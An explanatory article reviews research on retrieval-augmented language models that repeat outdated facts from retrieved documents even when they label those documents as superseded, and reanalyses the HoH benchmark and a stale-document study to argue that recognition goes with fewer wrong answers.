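# Why recognising information as outdated does not stop a language model from giving harmful answers

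## What outdated, aware and harmful mean in these studies

A large language model learns from text that ends at some date, so its information about anything that changed afterwards is missing or wrong. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches an outside source, such as the web or a company's files, and copies the text that best matches the question into the model's prompt. The model then answers using that text and what it learned in training. But the outside source can also be out of date. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that models repeat old information from retrieved documents, sometimes even when the same model, asked directly, labels the information as outdated.

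That finding can support the claim that harmful answers persist even though the model recognises information as outdated, or the much stronger claim that recognition makes harmful answers more likely. Readers can easily mistake the first claim for the second, partly because "outdated", "aware" and "harmful" have narrower meanings in these studies than in ordinary speech.

### How an old fact ends up in the prompt

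*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. One question is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", which refers to a post in the British royal household. Lord de Mauley held the post until 18 June 2024, when Lord Ashton of Hyde took over. The Wikipedia copy of 1 June 2024 therefore contains the sentence "The current Master of the Horse is Lord de Mauley", and the copy of 1 July names Lord Ashton instead. The first version is an outdated, or superseded, passage, meaning text that was correct when written but that later events have made incorrect. The second is the current passage.

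By default, the RAG system in HoH uses a search engine to retrieve twenty documents, then splits them into passages of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It picks the five passages closest to the question using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The prompt contains these five passages with their titles and the dates they were last changed, along with the question and today's date.

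The closeness measure provides no basis for ranking the sentence about Lord Ashton higher, because the two sentences differ only in a name and both contain the word "current". *VersionRAG* (2025) describes this problem more generally. A collection holds several versions of each document, and a standard system looks for the text that best fits the query, regardless of version.

There is often a good reason to keep the old version. The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2024), dated 15 June, gives Baron de Mauley's office as Master of the Horse. That was true on the day and for three more days, and because the list records who received which honour, there is no reason to amend it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that search engines add to the outdated material by caching pages and passing them on. Even the Independent's report of the change calls Lord de Mauley the "serving" Master of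 the Horse, because he was still due to ride in a parade.

All these passages are genuine, so the problem differs from an attack in which someone plants a false document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each supported by an official source with a date. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A 2020 memo on *Chevron* may have been accurate when it was written but could mislead a lawyer now.

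Whether a passage is "outdated" therefore depends on the question. For "Who was Master of the Horse in May 2024?", the old Wikipedia sentence is the right evidence and the new one is misleading. Ouyang and colleagues call a question "time-situated" if it specifies a date and "present-anchored" if it is about today without saying so. Their benchmark includes only present-anchored questions.

### What counts as a harmful answer

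HoH takes its scoring from an earlier benchmark, *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which has 4,409 factual questions, nearly half of them about facts that change over time. Human graders rated each answer perfect (1 point), acceptable (0.5), missing (0) or incorrect (−1). For automatic grading, the team merged the top two grades, leaving scores of 1, 0 and −1. "Missing" covers "I don't know", an empty reply after a system error and a request to clarify the question. A wrong answer loses a point because the team believes an invented answer damages users' trust more than a missing one.

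The average score is therefore the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong scores 0.20. One that gets 50 right and answers "unsure" to the rest scores 0.50.

In HoH, Ouyang and colleagues kept CRAG's three grades but renamed the lowest from "incorrect" to "harmful". A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, grades a reply as correct if it matches the reference answer, unsure if it instead explicitly expresses uncertainty, and harmful in all other cases. For example, the correct answer "Lord Ashton of Hyde" scores 1, "Unsure" scores 0, and "Lord de Mauley" scores −1, the same as an unrelated wrong answer such as "the Archbishop of Canterbury".

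"Harmful" is therefore too strong a word for what was measured. Nobody assessed the consequences of the answers, and naming the wrong peer would hurt almost no one. The grade also doesn't show whether the model took its answer from the outdated passage or went wrong in some other way.

Ahmed and colleagues do record that difference, using an automatic judge that sorts each answer as timely, superseded or unclear. Their main measure, the poisoning rate, is the share of questions answered correctly unaided that the model gets wrong once an outdated document is in the prompt. They count an unclear reply as a failure, whereas HoH treats an explicit "unsure" as neutral. The denominators also differ, because the poisoning rate excludes questions the model got wrong unaided. The poisoning rate therefore can't be compared directly with HoH's harmful rate.

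### Abstention and safety refusal

The middle grade matters because it lets the model avoid committing to an answer. The short-answer prompt in HoH instructs the model to reply "Unsure" if it is not sure. Researchers call this abstention, which *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines as not giving a definitive answer and instead expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification or replying "I don't know".

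Other papers use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, lists three grounds for declining: the question has no clear answer, the model lacks confidence, or an answer would conflict with human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give an example of each. A question about the release date of *Casino Royale* is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote an invented novel has no answer for the model to know. A model could answer a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, but it should decline.

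Declining the lock-picking request is a safety refusal, whereas the only reason to decline the question about the Master of the Horse would be that the evidence does not settle it. For outdated documents, abstention means declining to answer for lack of reliable evidence. A model can be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still hardly ever abstain in this sense.

"Refusal training" can mean training a model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, or training it to decline unsafe requests. *R-Tuning* (2023) takes the first approach, identifying questions beyond the model's knowledge and training the model not to answer them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies that method to models with retrieval, calling it refusal post-training and using "I don't know" as a target reply. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025),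 refusal training is a form of safety training, used for OpenAI's o3 model. The two abilities may be partly connected inside a model, since Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found overlapping but distinguishable mechanisms in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Still, a result about one kind of refusal needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to the other.

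### Three ways to measure awareness

In these studies, "awareness" means something researchers can record, either a label the model produces or a signal in its internal workings. The term does not imply that the model has experiences.

The simplest way to measure awareness is to ask the model in a separate prompt. Ouyang and colleagues give the model the question, the documents and a candidate answer, and ask whether that answer is the most relevant and current one, yes or no. If the model answers "yes" to Lord Ashton, the current answer, it has current awareness on this question. If it answers "no" to Lord de Mauley, the outdated one, it has outdated awareness. A model that answered "no" to every candidate would score perfectly on outdated awareness and zero on current awareness, so a high rate of outdated labels is weak evidence that a model can tell outdated text from current text unless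 we also know how it labels current text.

A label obtained this way need not affect the answer, because each run of a language model starts afresh from its fixed weights and the text of its prompt. When the model answers "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", its prompt contains the documents and their dates, but not the "no" it gave about Lord de Mauley in the other run. The tasks also differ. In one run the model checks a single name it has been given, and is told to assume that the search has found all the latest documents. In the other it has to come up with a name itself. A mismatch between the two runs may mean only that the answering prompt did not lead the model to compare the dates, as the checking prompt asked it to. Saying that the model knew the information was outdated and ignored this is a much stronger claim.

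A second method puts the label and the answer in the same response, which brings the judgement closer to the behaviour. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues have the model write a two-line reply that judges whether a piece of old evidence applies at a given date and chooses between the old and the new answer. The order of the lines matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A verdict on the first line therefore becomes part of the input for the answer, while one written after the answer cannot have guided it and may have been made to fit. Asking for a verdict also changes the task, so the result describes how a model behaves when told to check dates, an instruction most users never give.

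Instead of relying on the label, researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations, and what it reveals depends on what researchers trained it to predict. Ahmed and colleagues use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the model would give the timely or the superseded answer without the document. They warn that accurate predictions do not establish that the model explicitly recognises which answer is timely. A probe can also pick up information that the model does not use to produce its answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes.

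### Two quantities

With a label and a grade for each question, the two claims from the start become two different calculations. The first quantity is

P(harmful | labelled outdated)

which reads: of the questions where the model labelled the old information as outdated, the share that ended in a harmful answer. If it is above zero, harm persists despite awareness. The second is

P(harmful | labelled outdated) − P(harmful | not so labelled)

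or the harmful share among labelled questions minus the harmful share among the rest. A negative value means that awareness goes with less harm, a positive value that it goes with more.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions like the one about the Master of the Horse, includes both the old and the new passage in each prompt, and collects the labels separately. The numbers are invented.

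| | Correct | Unsure | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outdated | 39 | 6 | 15 | 60 |
| Not so labelled | 14 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| All questions | 53 | 12 | 35 | 100 |

The first quantity is 15/60, or 25%, so the model still gave a harmful answer in a quarter of the cases where it labelled the old information correctly. The harmful share in the second row is 20/40, or 50%, so the second quantity is 25% − 50% = −25 percentage points. Harmful answers were therefore half as common when the model was aware that the information was outdated.

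If the top row stayed the same but only 4 of the 40 unlabelled questions ended in a harmful answer, the first quantity would still be 25%. The second would be 25% − 10% = +15 points, meaning that awareness went with more harm. Readers cannot distinguish this case from the previous one if a study reports only the top row.

Reversing the first quantity can mislead in a different way. In the table as printed, the model had labelled the old information as outdated in 15 of its 35 harmful answers, or 43%. But it applied the label to 60% of all questions, so labelled questions are under-represented among the harmful answers.

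The choice of comparison group also matters. In a benchmark like HoH, which tests both kinds of awareness, questions fall into four groups: the model recognised only the old information, only the new, both or neither. "Labelled outdated" covers the old-only group and the group with both. Comparing the old-only group with the new-only group is a different comparison because two labels change at once. Any gap could come from the model failing to recognise the new answer as easily as from it recognising the old one.

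Even a clear positive difference would only be a correlation. Questions that get an "outdated" label may be harder or come with more confusing passages, and either could raise the rate of wrong answers even if the label had no effect. To test whether recognition itself does harm, a researcher would have to change what the model recognises while keeping the question and passages the same.

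## A large benchmark that compares recognition with wrong answers

The claim that recognising outdated information does not prevent harm comes from HoH, which Ouyang and colleagues published in July 2025 and which describes an "intriguing gap" between the two. The largest model tested gave more harmful answers on questions where it recognised only the old information than on questions where it recognised only the new. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a model can identify information as outdated and still use it, and they suggest that further alignment may be needed. Their results support a weaker claim than their wording suggests, and are evidence against the idea that recognition makes harm more likely.

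### From Wikipedia edits to test questions

Ouyang and colleagues compared six monthly copies of Wikipedia, from June to November 2024. They used a diff algorithm, which finds the differences between two versions of a text, to identify sentences that changed from one month to the next. This produced 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences.

Most edits to Wikipedia change the wording, not the facts. The team therefore used simple rules to remove spelling corrections, swapped pronouns, routine substitutions such as "United States" for "USA", and edits that only added or deleted text. That left about 943,000 pairs. The team then trained a small language model on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs and used it to pick out the edits that changed a fact, which left about 134,000 pairs.

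Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct turned each of these pairs into a question with two contradictory answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new. Language models then checked that the question was clear and that the answers differed. The team dropped any question that failed three times. This left 96,124 questions, nearly all with an answer that had changed only once. People reviewed 500 of them and found the answers accurate in 99.2% of cases and the questions clear and complete in 98.4%.

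Not all the questions are as simple as the one about the Master of the Horse. An awkward one is which opponent the Jamaican football team played in "the match after which the caps and goals" in its Wikipedia article are correct. The correct answer changed over time from Canada to Dominica to Venezuela. A model could easily get this wrong for reasons that have little to do with dates.

For the experiments, the team sorted all the questions into ten clusters by similarity and drew 1,000 at random from each. The main models were Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion. The team also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,000 questions, but reports no awareness results for it. The answering prompt included the dates of the passages and an instruction to give an answer that was up to date as of today.

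### One old passage and many more wrong answers

In most of these tests, the researchers chose the passages themselves instead of relying on a search engine. They used current passages, outdated passages and "distracting" ones, which resemble the question but do not help answer it. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
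|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 15.07 | 2.13 |
| One outdated, one distracting | 83.07 | 79.73 | 71.21 |
| One current, six distracting | 4.59 | 5.97 | 4.62 |
| One current, one outdated, five distracting | 15.89 | 20.75 | 20.85 |

Without documents, Qwen replied "Unsure" to 97% of the questions, Llama-8B to 81% and Llama-70B to 62%. That was usually the best they could do, because the facts had changed after their training data ended. When the prompt contained an outdated passage and no current one, most of this caution disappeared, and Qwen's harmful rate rose by 69 percentage points.

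This is the paper's most dramatic result, but it is weak evidence about awareness because nothing in such a prompt shows that the fact has changed. A careful person who read in a five-month-old article that Lord de Mauley was Master of the Horse would probably repeat it too. To avoid the error, the model would have to reply "Unsure" whenever a fact might have changed since the article was last edited, even though many of those facts would still be true.

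The last two rows are a better test. Both prompts contain seven passages, including the current one, and the only difference is that an outdated passage replaces one of the distracting ones. That replacement more than tripled the harmful rate in every model. Here the model had what it needed to answer correctly: both versions of the fact, the date of each passage and an instruction to be up to date.

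When HoH's own search engine and retrieval step picked the passages, the harmful rates were between 13% and 17%. Those figures include both questions where the system found the current passage and questions where it did not.

### The same passages in a different order

A model that compared the dates would give the same answer whichever passage came first. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by giving the models one current and one outdated passage and changing only the order. The table again shows the percentage of harmful answers.

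| Order of the two passages | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10.05 | 17.20 | 21.68 | 12.6 |
| Newest first | 6.17 | 15.77 | 34.30 | 16.7 |
| Oldest first | 14.03 | 19.17 | 8.50 | 9.7 |

Qwen gave four times as many harmful answers when the newest passage came first as when it came last. Llama-70B showed the opposite pattern, giving less than half as many when the newest passage came first. The simplest explanation is that Qwen relies more on the last passage and Llama-70B on the first, although the harmful grade does not record which passage a wrong answer came from.

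Adding distracting passages made the problem worse for Qwen but lessened it for GPT-4o. With five added and the passages ordered newest first, 40.69% of Qwen's answers were harmful and 37.92% were correct, for a score of −2.77. Replying "Unsure" to every question would have scored zero. With five added, GPT-4o's harmful rate was 17.9% with the newest first and 16.8% with the oldest first, so the order hardly mattered any more.

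The short-answer format does not explain the effect either. When Qwen could write freely, its rate of harmful answers was 45.80% with the newest passage first and 15.52% with the oldest first.

These results limit what one could conclude from a link between awareness and harm. Swapping the order of two passages changed Qwen's rate of harmful answers by 26 points, even though the information about dates stayed the same. A model this sensitive to position could correctly label the old answer as outdated in one run and still repeat it in another.

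### The yes/no test

Ouyang and colleagues ran their yes/no checking prompt on both the current and the outdated answer to each question. They then grouped the questions by the two resulting labels and looked at how the model had answered each question when asked normally.

Each entry below gives the percentages of harmful, unsure and correct answers, in that order. The replies in the first column follow from the definitions of the two kinds of awareness.

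| Reply to current answer / to old answer | Awareness | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No / yes | Neither | 72.67 / 2.63 / 24.70 | 50.44 / 15.75 / 33.81 | 49.41 / 23.92 / 26.67 |
| No / no | Outdated only | 35.94 / 11.64 / 52.42 | 24.26 / 23.12 / 52.61 | 21.75 / 33.95 / 44.30 |
| Yes / yes | Current only | 23.25 / 0.25 / 76.49 | 23.64 / 7.59 / 68.77 | 22.30 / 16.45 / 61.25 |
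| Yes / no | Both | 4.22 / 2.54 / 93.24 | 7.47 / 8.67 / 83.86 | 6.37 / 16.88 / 76.75 |

The paper says that Llama-70B produced 11% more harmful outputs with outdated awareness alone than with current awareness alone. The two middle rows of its table give rates of 35.94% and 23.25%, a difference of 12.7 percentage points, or 55% in relative terms. The direction of the claim is right, but the 11% figure is wrong in both absolute and relative terms.

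The other two models do not show the pattern. The gap is only 0.6 points for Llama-8B and 0.6 points in the opposite direction for Qwen. The paper claims only that "some models" behave this way, but just one model supports the striking version of the claim.

### Recognising the old answer goes with less harm

Even for Llama-70B, the comparison cannot show that outdated awareness goes with more harm, because the two rows differ in both labels. Isolating outdated awareness requires comparing rows that differ only in that label.

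When Llama-70B accepted the current answer to a question, 23.25% of its answers were harmful if it also accepted the old answer, compared with 4.22% if it rejected the old one. The harmful rate likewise falls from 23.64% to 7.47% for Llama-8B, and from 22.30% to 6.37% for Qwen.

The same holds for questions where the model wrongly rejected the current answer. The harmful rate is 35.94% with outdated awareness and 72.67% without it for Llama-70B, 24.26% and 50.44% for Llama-8B, and 21.75% and 49.41% for Qwen. In all six comparisons, the harmful rate is lower with outdated awareness, by between 16 and 37 percentage points.

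The replies behind the labels help to explain the supposed paradox. The "outdated only" group consists of questions where the model rejected both the outdated answer and the correct one, while "current only" consists of questions where it accepted both. The model therefore did not tell the two answers apart in either group, although "outdated only" sounds as if it spotted the old information and used it anyway. As expected, Llama-70B gave the right answer less often after rejecting it in the checking run (52%) than after accepting it (76%).

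The name of the "neither" group is also misleading, because the model did distinguish the answers but got them the wrong way round, rejecting the new one and accepting the old one. Llama-70B gave a harmful answer to 73% of these questions, so most of its answers matched its mistaken judgement.

The "unsure" replies are also consistent with this. Llama-70B replied "Unsure" 11.64% of the time after rejecting both candidates and 0.25% of the time after accepting both. The other models also abstained at least twice as often after two rejections. Abstaining is sensible if a model finds neither answer acceptable, so labels and behaviour match more closely than the phrase "intriguing gap" suggests.

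### A habit of answering "no"

Some rejections of the outdated answer may reflect only a tendency to answer "no". Qwen rejected the outdated answer in 77.2% of cases but accepted the current answer in only 41.3%. Exactly half of the candidate answers were correct, but Qwen answered "no" to about 68% of them.

Llama-70B did much better, accepting 75.2% of the current answers and rejecting 87.2% of the old ones. Llama-8B accepted 72.0% of the current answers but rejected only 58.5% of the old ones, so it leaned slightly towards saying "yes".

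Braun (2025) studied this kind of habit in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. He took two-option questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", and rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models then chose the option corresponding to "no" 31% to 203% more often. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in HoH, the count rose from 479 to 1,391 out of 3,394. When Braun asked the models whether they *disagreed* with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still favoured "no".

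The tendency clearly depends on the task, since the same Llama-8B leaned towards "yes" in HoH. A habit of answering "no" therefore plausibly explains many of Qwen's outdated labels, but it is a poor explanation for Llama-8B's. The checking prompt asks whether an answer is both the most relevant and the most current, so a model might also answer "no" because the answer seems incomplete or the question seems odd.

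### How many questions are in each group

The paper does not report the sizes of the four groups, which are needed to calculate the overall harmful rate among questions labelled "outdated". But the sizes can be calculated from other figures in the paper if the graded answers come from the test with five passages (one current, one outdated and three distracting, with the most relevant first).

Let *b* be the share of questions where Llama-70B had both kinds of awareness. Its current awareness was 75.2% in total, so the "current only" share is 0.752 − *b*. Its outdated awareness was 87.2%, so the "outdated only" share is 0.872 − *b*. The four shares add up to 1, which leaves *b* − 0.624 for "neither". Each group's share multiplied by its harmful rate must add up to the overall harmful rate in the five-passage test, which was 15.39%:

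4.22*b* + 23.25(0.752 − *b*) + 35.94(0.872 − *b*) + 72.67(*b* − 0.624) = 15.39

The solution is *b* = 0.673. The calculation does not use the rates of correct and unsure answers, so they provide a check. With these shares, the rates come to 80.44% correct and 4.17% unsure, exactly as in the paper. For the other two models, the same method reproduces both rates to within 0.02 points, so the assumption about the five passages is almost certainly right.

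The first four rows below give the reconstructed share of questions in each group, and the last two give the harmful rates calculated from those shares.

| | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Outdated only | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Current only | 8% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 67% | 42% | 31% |
| Harmful, if labelled outdated | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| Harmful, if not so labelled | 42% | 31% | 37% |

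The last two rows show that harm persists after recognition. Between 11% and 16% of the questions where the model labelled the old answer as outdated still ended in a harmful answer. But the rate was two to four times as high where the model did not apply the label, a gap of 31 percentage points for Llama-70B, 19 for Llama-8B and 22 for Qwen. These figures don't suggest that recognition increases harm.

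Qwen rejected both answers in 46% of cases, its most common combination of replies. Counting all of these cases as recognition of outdated information would greatly overstate how often Qwen can tell old information from new.

Finally, the original 12.7-point gap in Llama-70B is probably real, but it is a difference between rejecting both answers and accepting both. If the awareness test used all 10,000 questions, the model's two middle groups contain roughly 2,000 and 800 questions, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of that size. The 0.6-point gaps in the other models are well within the range of chance.

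### Wrong answers despite both kinds of awareness

The strongest evidence for an awareness-behaviour gap comes from the group where the model correctly judged both answers. A general habit of saying "yes" or "no" could not produce both correct judgements on a single question, though a model could still make them by luck. In this group, 4.22% of Llama-70B's answers, 7.47% of Llama-8B's and 6.37% of Qwen's were still harmful.

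Some of these errors would have happened even without an outdated passage. When the prompt contained only the current passage and four distracting ones, the harmful rates were 4.52%, 5.24% and 4.44%. Llama-70B's harmful rate in the "both" group was slightly below its own baseline, while the other two models' rates were about two percentage points above theirs.

That comparison probably understates the effect of the old passages. Questions where a model judges both answers correctly are likely to be easier than average, so its error rate on them might have been lower still without the outdated passage. To find out, a researcher would need to rerun exactly these questions without that passage.

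In the manual review, 0.8% of the reference answers were inaccurate and 1.6% of the questions were unclear or incomplete. If similar benchmark flaws affect the "both" group, they could also account for a noticeable part of a 4% harmful rate.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage over the others. A human check reduces the concern about its grading. Among the answers checked, every one it graded as harmful was harmful (100% precision), and it missed 1.5% of the harmful answers (98.5% recall).

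More importantly, the awareness table shows only a correlation. Harmful rates may be lower among "aware" questions partly because those questions are easier, so the table does not establish that teaching a model to recognise old information would reduce its rate of harmful answers by 19 or 31 points. The same objection applies to the paper's comparison between the two middle groups.

The benchmark may also not represent ordinary use well. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated passages are mostly earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and so look very similar to the current ones. Real outdated sources differ more in style and origin, which could make them easier to recognise, or could make a well-written old source more persuasive than a poorly written new one.

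### Evidence from newer models

All the models in HoH date from 2024, and later models handle some of these situations better. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) measures how accuracy changes when outdated passages are added to a prompt that contained only correct evidence. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 70.8% to 64.6%, Qwen3.8-27B from 70.1% to 63.9%, and GLM-4.7-Flash from 64.2% to 56.8%.

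In HoH's five-passage test, replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one had lowered the share of correct answers by 12 points for Llama-70B, 19 for Llama-8B and 22 for Qwen. The questions differ, so the two sets of figures do not measure progress precisely, but outdated passages evidently still cause errors in newer models. They were the least harmful of the four kinds of distraction in the 2026 tests, where the most damaging adversarial passages lowered each model's score by more than 35 points.

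A much stronger model can still fail badly when it has no current passage to compare with the outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had previously got right.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to HoH for the case where both versions are present. The researchers gave models an old and a new version of the same Wikipedia page, in both orders, with the date of each version and the date on which someone had supposedly collected it. The collection date is irrelevant to which version is more current. Yet when the researchers swapped the two collection dates so that the old version's matched the date in the question, five open-weight models gave the up-to-date answer less often, by 38 to 51 points.

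GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects in the same kind of test. Extra reasoning also reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. The strongest current models may therefore be much less likely to confuse old and new versions in the way seen in HoH, at least when both versions have clear dates.

A model that can recognise the current answer may still fail to produce it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports that in evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark on changing facts, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. HoH's checking and answering prompts differ in a similar way, because in both benchmarks the easier task supplies the right answer and the harder one does not.

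None of these later studies repeats HoH's awareness test on a newer model, which would mean asking the model to judge both answers and comparing its judgements with the answer it gives unprompted. The 4% to 7% rate of harmful answers among questions with both kinds of awareness therefore comes from three 2024 models, and the rate for current models could be higher or lower.

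## Labelling a document as superseded, then following it

Most of the facts in HoH had changed after the models' training data ended, so a model usually had to find the current answer in its prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when a model already gives the current answer unaided and an outdated document then contradicts it. For the medical questions, they also asked two models, in a separate prompt, whether each document was current or superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded. Yet of 53 questions that it had answered correctly unaided, it no longer answered 35 correctly once those documents were added to the prompt.

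These figures show that a model can correctly label a document as superseded and still give a harmful answer. They are much weaker evidence that the model recognised the document as outdated and disregarded this, because the prompt included an instruction to follow the document and Llama also labelled nearly half of the *current* documents as superseded.

### One-line documents

Of the 317 reversals, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each comes with a question, the current correct answer, the formerly correct answer, and a document supporting each answer. Ahmed and colleagues mention a medical example: vitamin D with calcium was once a standard recommendation for preventing fractures, but official guidance later withdrew or narrowed that advice.

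Each document the model receives is a single line with a year and a recommendation. In the plainest version, an outdated document would look something like this (the year and recommendation are invented): "Retrieved documentation from 2008: give vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures." The current document has the same format.

A real guideline would include reasons, the name of the organisation that issued it and perhaps a notice that it had expired. Those details could make an old document more persuasive or easier to reject, so the rates below may not apply to full-length documents.

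### How often one line overturns a correct answer

The poisoning rate from the first section can be written as a formula. For each model, let *E* be the set of questions it answers correctly without a document. Then

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[answer with the outdated document ≠ current answer]

where |E| is the number of questions in *E*. The sum runs over those questions and adds 1 each time the model no longer gives the current answer.

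Llama-3.1-70B, for example, answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly unaided. With the outdated document in the prompt, it no longer gave the correct answer to 58 of those 64. The poisoning rate covers only questions the model answered correctly unaided, so its rate in medicine was 58/64, or 91%.

This restriction matters because a model that had never learned about a change would otherwise look as if the document had misled it. Models have often not learned about recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on the 87 medical reversals, and their unaided accuracy ranged from 61% to 90%. On 33 older reversals, which happened years before training, 11 of the 12 models scored at least 94%.

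A correct unaided answer may still be fragile. The model's training text probably contains both the old recommendation and the new one, and the model may only slightly favour the new one. A single line of text could then be enough to make it give the old one.

GPT-4o was the automatic judge. To check its grading, two people labelled 200 of the answers and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's label matched the final human label on 185 (92.5%), so grading errors are unlikely to explain the high rates in this table.

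| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |

Every model did worst in medicine, where the pooled rate across all four was 80%, compared with 27% in software. Larger models were no safer overall. In both families, the larger model lost more of its correct answers in medicine and fewer in software.

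The much stronger GPT-5.5 shows the same contrast. It answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly unaided. Outdated documents overturned 89% of those correct answers in medicine (the 74 of 83 mentioned earlier), but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small for precise rates. The labelling experiment used only medical questions, so its failure rates are probably higher than they would be in other fields.

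The rates in the table also come from the most forceful prompt in the study. It falsely described the outdated line as the "most current retrieved documentation" and included a follow instruction, which told the model to prefer the document over its prior knowledge.

### The same test with current documents

A model might lose correct answers because it handles documents badly in general. To check this, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the medical test with the current documents and the same instruction to follow them. Four of the six models gave the current answer to all 87 questions, and Qwen-7B and Llama-8B each gave it to 86. Depending on the model, the current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong without them, and no correct answer became wrong.

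The abstract gives the 97–100% range right after the poisoning rates for all four fields, but this control covers only medicine. The percentages are also based on only 23 to 36 initially wrong answers per model.

The control rules out a general inability to use documents. It doesn't test whether a model takes a document's age into account, since a model that followed every document, old or new, would also score 100%.

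The models did not follow every document, however. The current document corrected Llama-8B's unaided answer in 32 of the 33 cases where that answer was wrong, but the outdated document overturned it in only 37 of the 56 cases where it was right. Llama-8B may have given less weight to old documents, or its correct answers may be harder to overturn than its incorrect ones. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations.

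### What the follow instruction adds

To find out how much of the damage came from the prompt's wording, Ahmed and colleagues varied two parts of it independently. The line about the document began either with the neutral "Retrieved documentation from" and the year, or with the false "most current" label. The prompt then either included or omitted the instruction to follow the document.

They ran all four combinations on Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. Each combination used medical questions that the model had answered correctly unaided, 51 for Qwen and 53 for Llama. The table shows the poisoning rates.

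| Label on the document | Follow instruction | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, adding the follow instruction raised the number of failures from 19 to 38 for Qwen and from 16 to 35 for Llama. In each model, 19 correct answers became wrong and no wrong answer became correct. A result this one-sided would occur by chance about four times in a million.

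Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the "most current" label did not cause the effect. This holds when the follow instruction is present, since the label then made no detectable difference. But without the instruction, the false label raised Qwen's failures from 19 to 31, while Llama's rose only from 16 to 18. Qwen was therefore sensitive to a bare claim that a document was current, even though the year was still there.

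Outdated documents also caused failures in law, software and platform policy. With a neutral label and no follow instruction, Qwen lost 29% to 44% of its correct answers in these fields, and Llama lost 15% to 17%. With both the "most current" label and the follow instruction, Qwen lost 35% to 62% and Llama lost 20% to 42%. The wording made less difference in some of these fields than in medicine. In law, for example, Llama's loss rose only from 17% to 20%.

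### What the two models called the documents

None of this shows whether a model recognises an outdated document, so Ahmed and colleagues also showed the same two models the current and the outdated recommendation for each of the 87 medical questions, one at a time. The prompt gave the source's date and the date for which the judgement should hold, and the models had to label each recommendation current, superseded or uncertain.

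| Model and document | "Current" | "Superseded" | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, outdated documents | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-8B, current documents | 48 | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen-7B, outdated documents | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| Qwen-7B, current documents | 86 | 0 | 1 |

Llama's perfect score on the outdated documents looks less impressive because it also labelled current documents as superseded. It used the label 126 times and was wrong 39 of those times (31%).

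Qwen withheld the label "current" from 77 of the 87 outdated documents and from only one of the current ones. It almost never used the word "superseded", so by a strict count it recognised only one outdated document. If "uncertain" also counts as a warning, Qwen distinguished outdated documents from current ones much better than Llama did.

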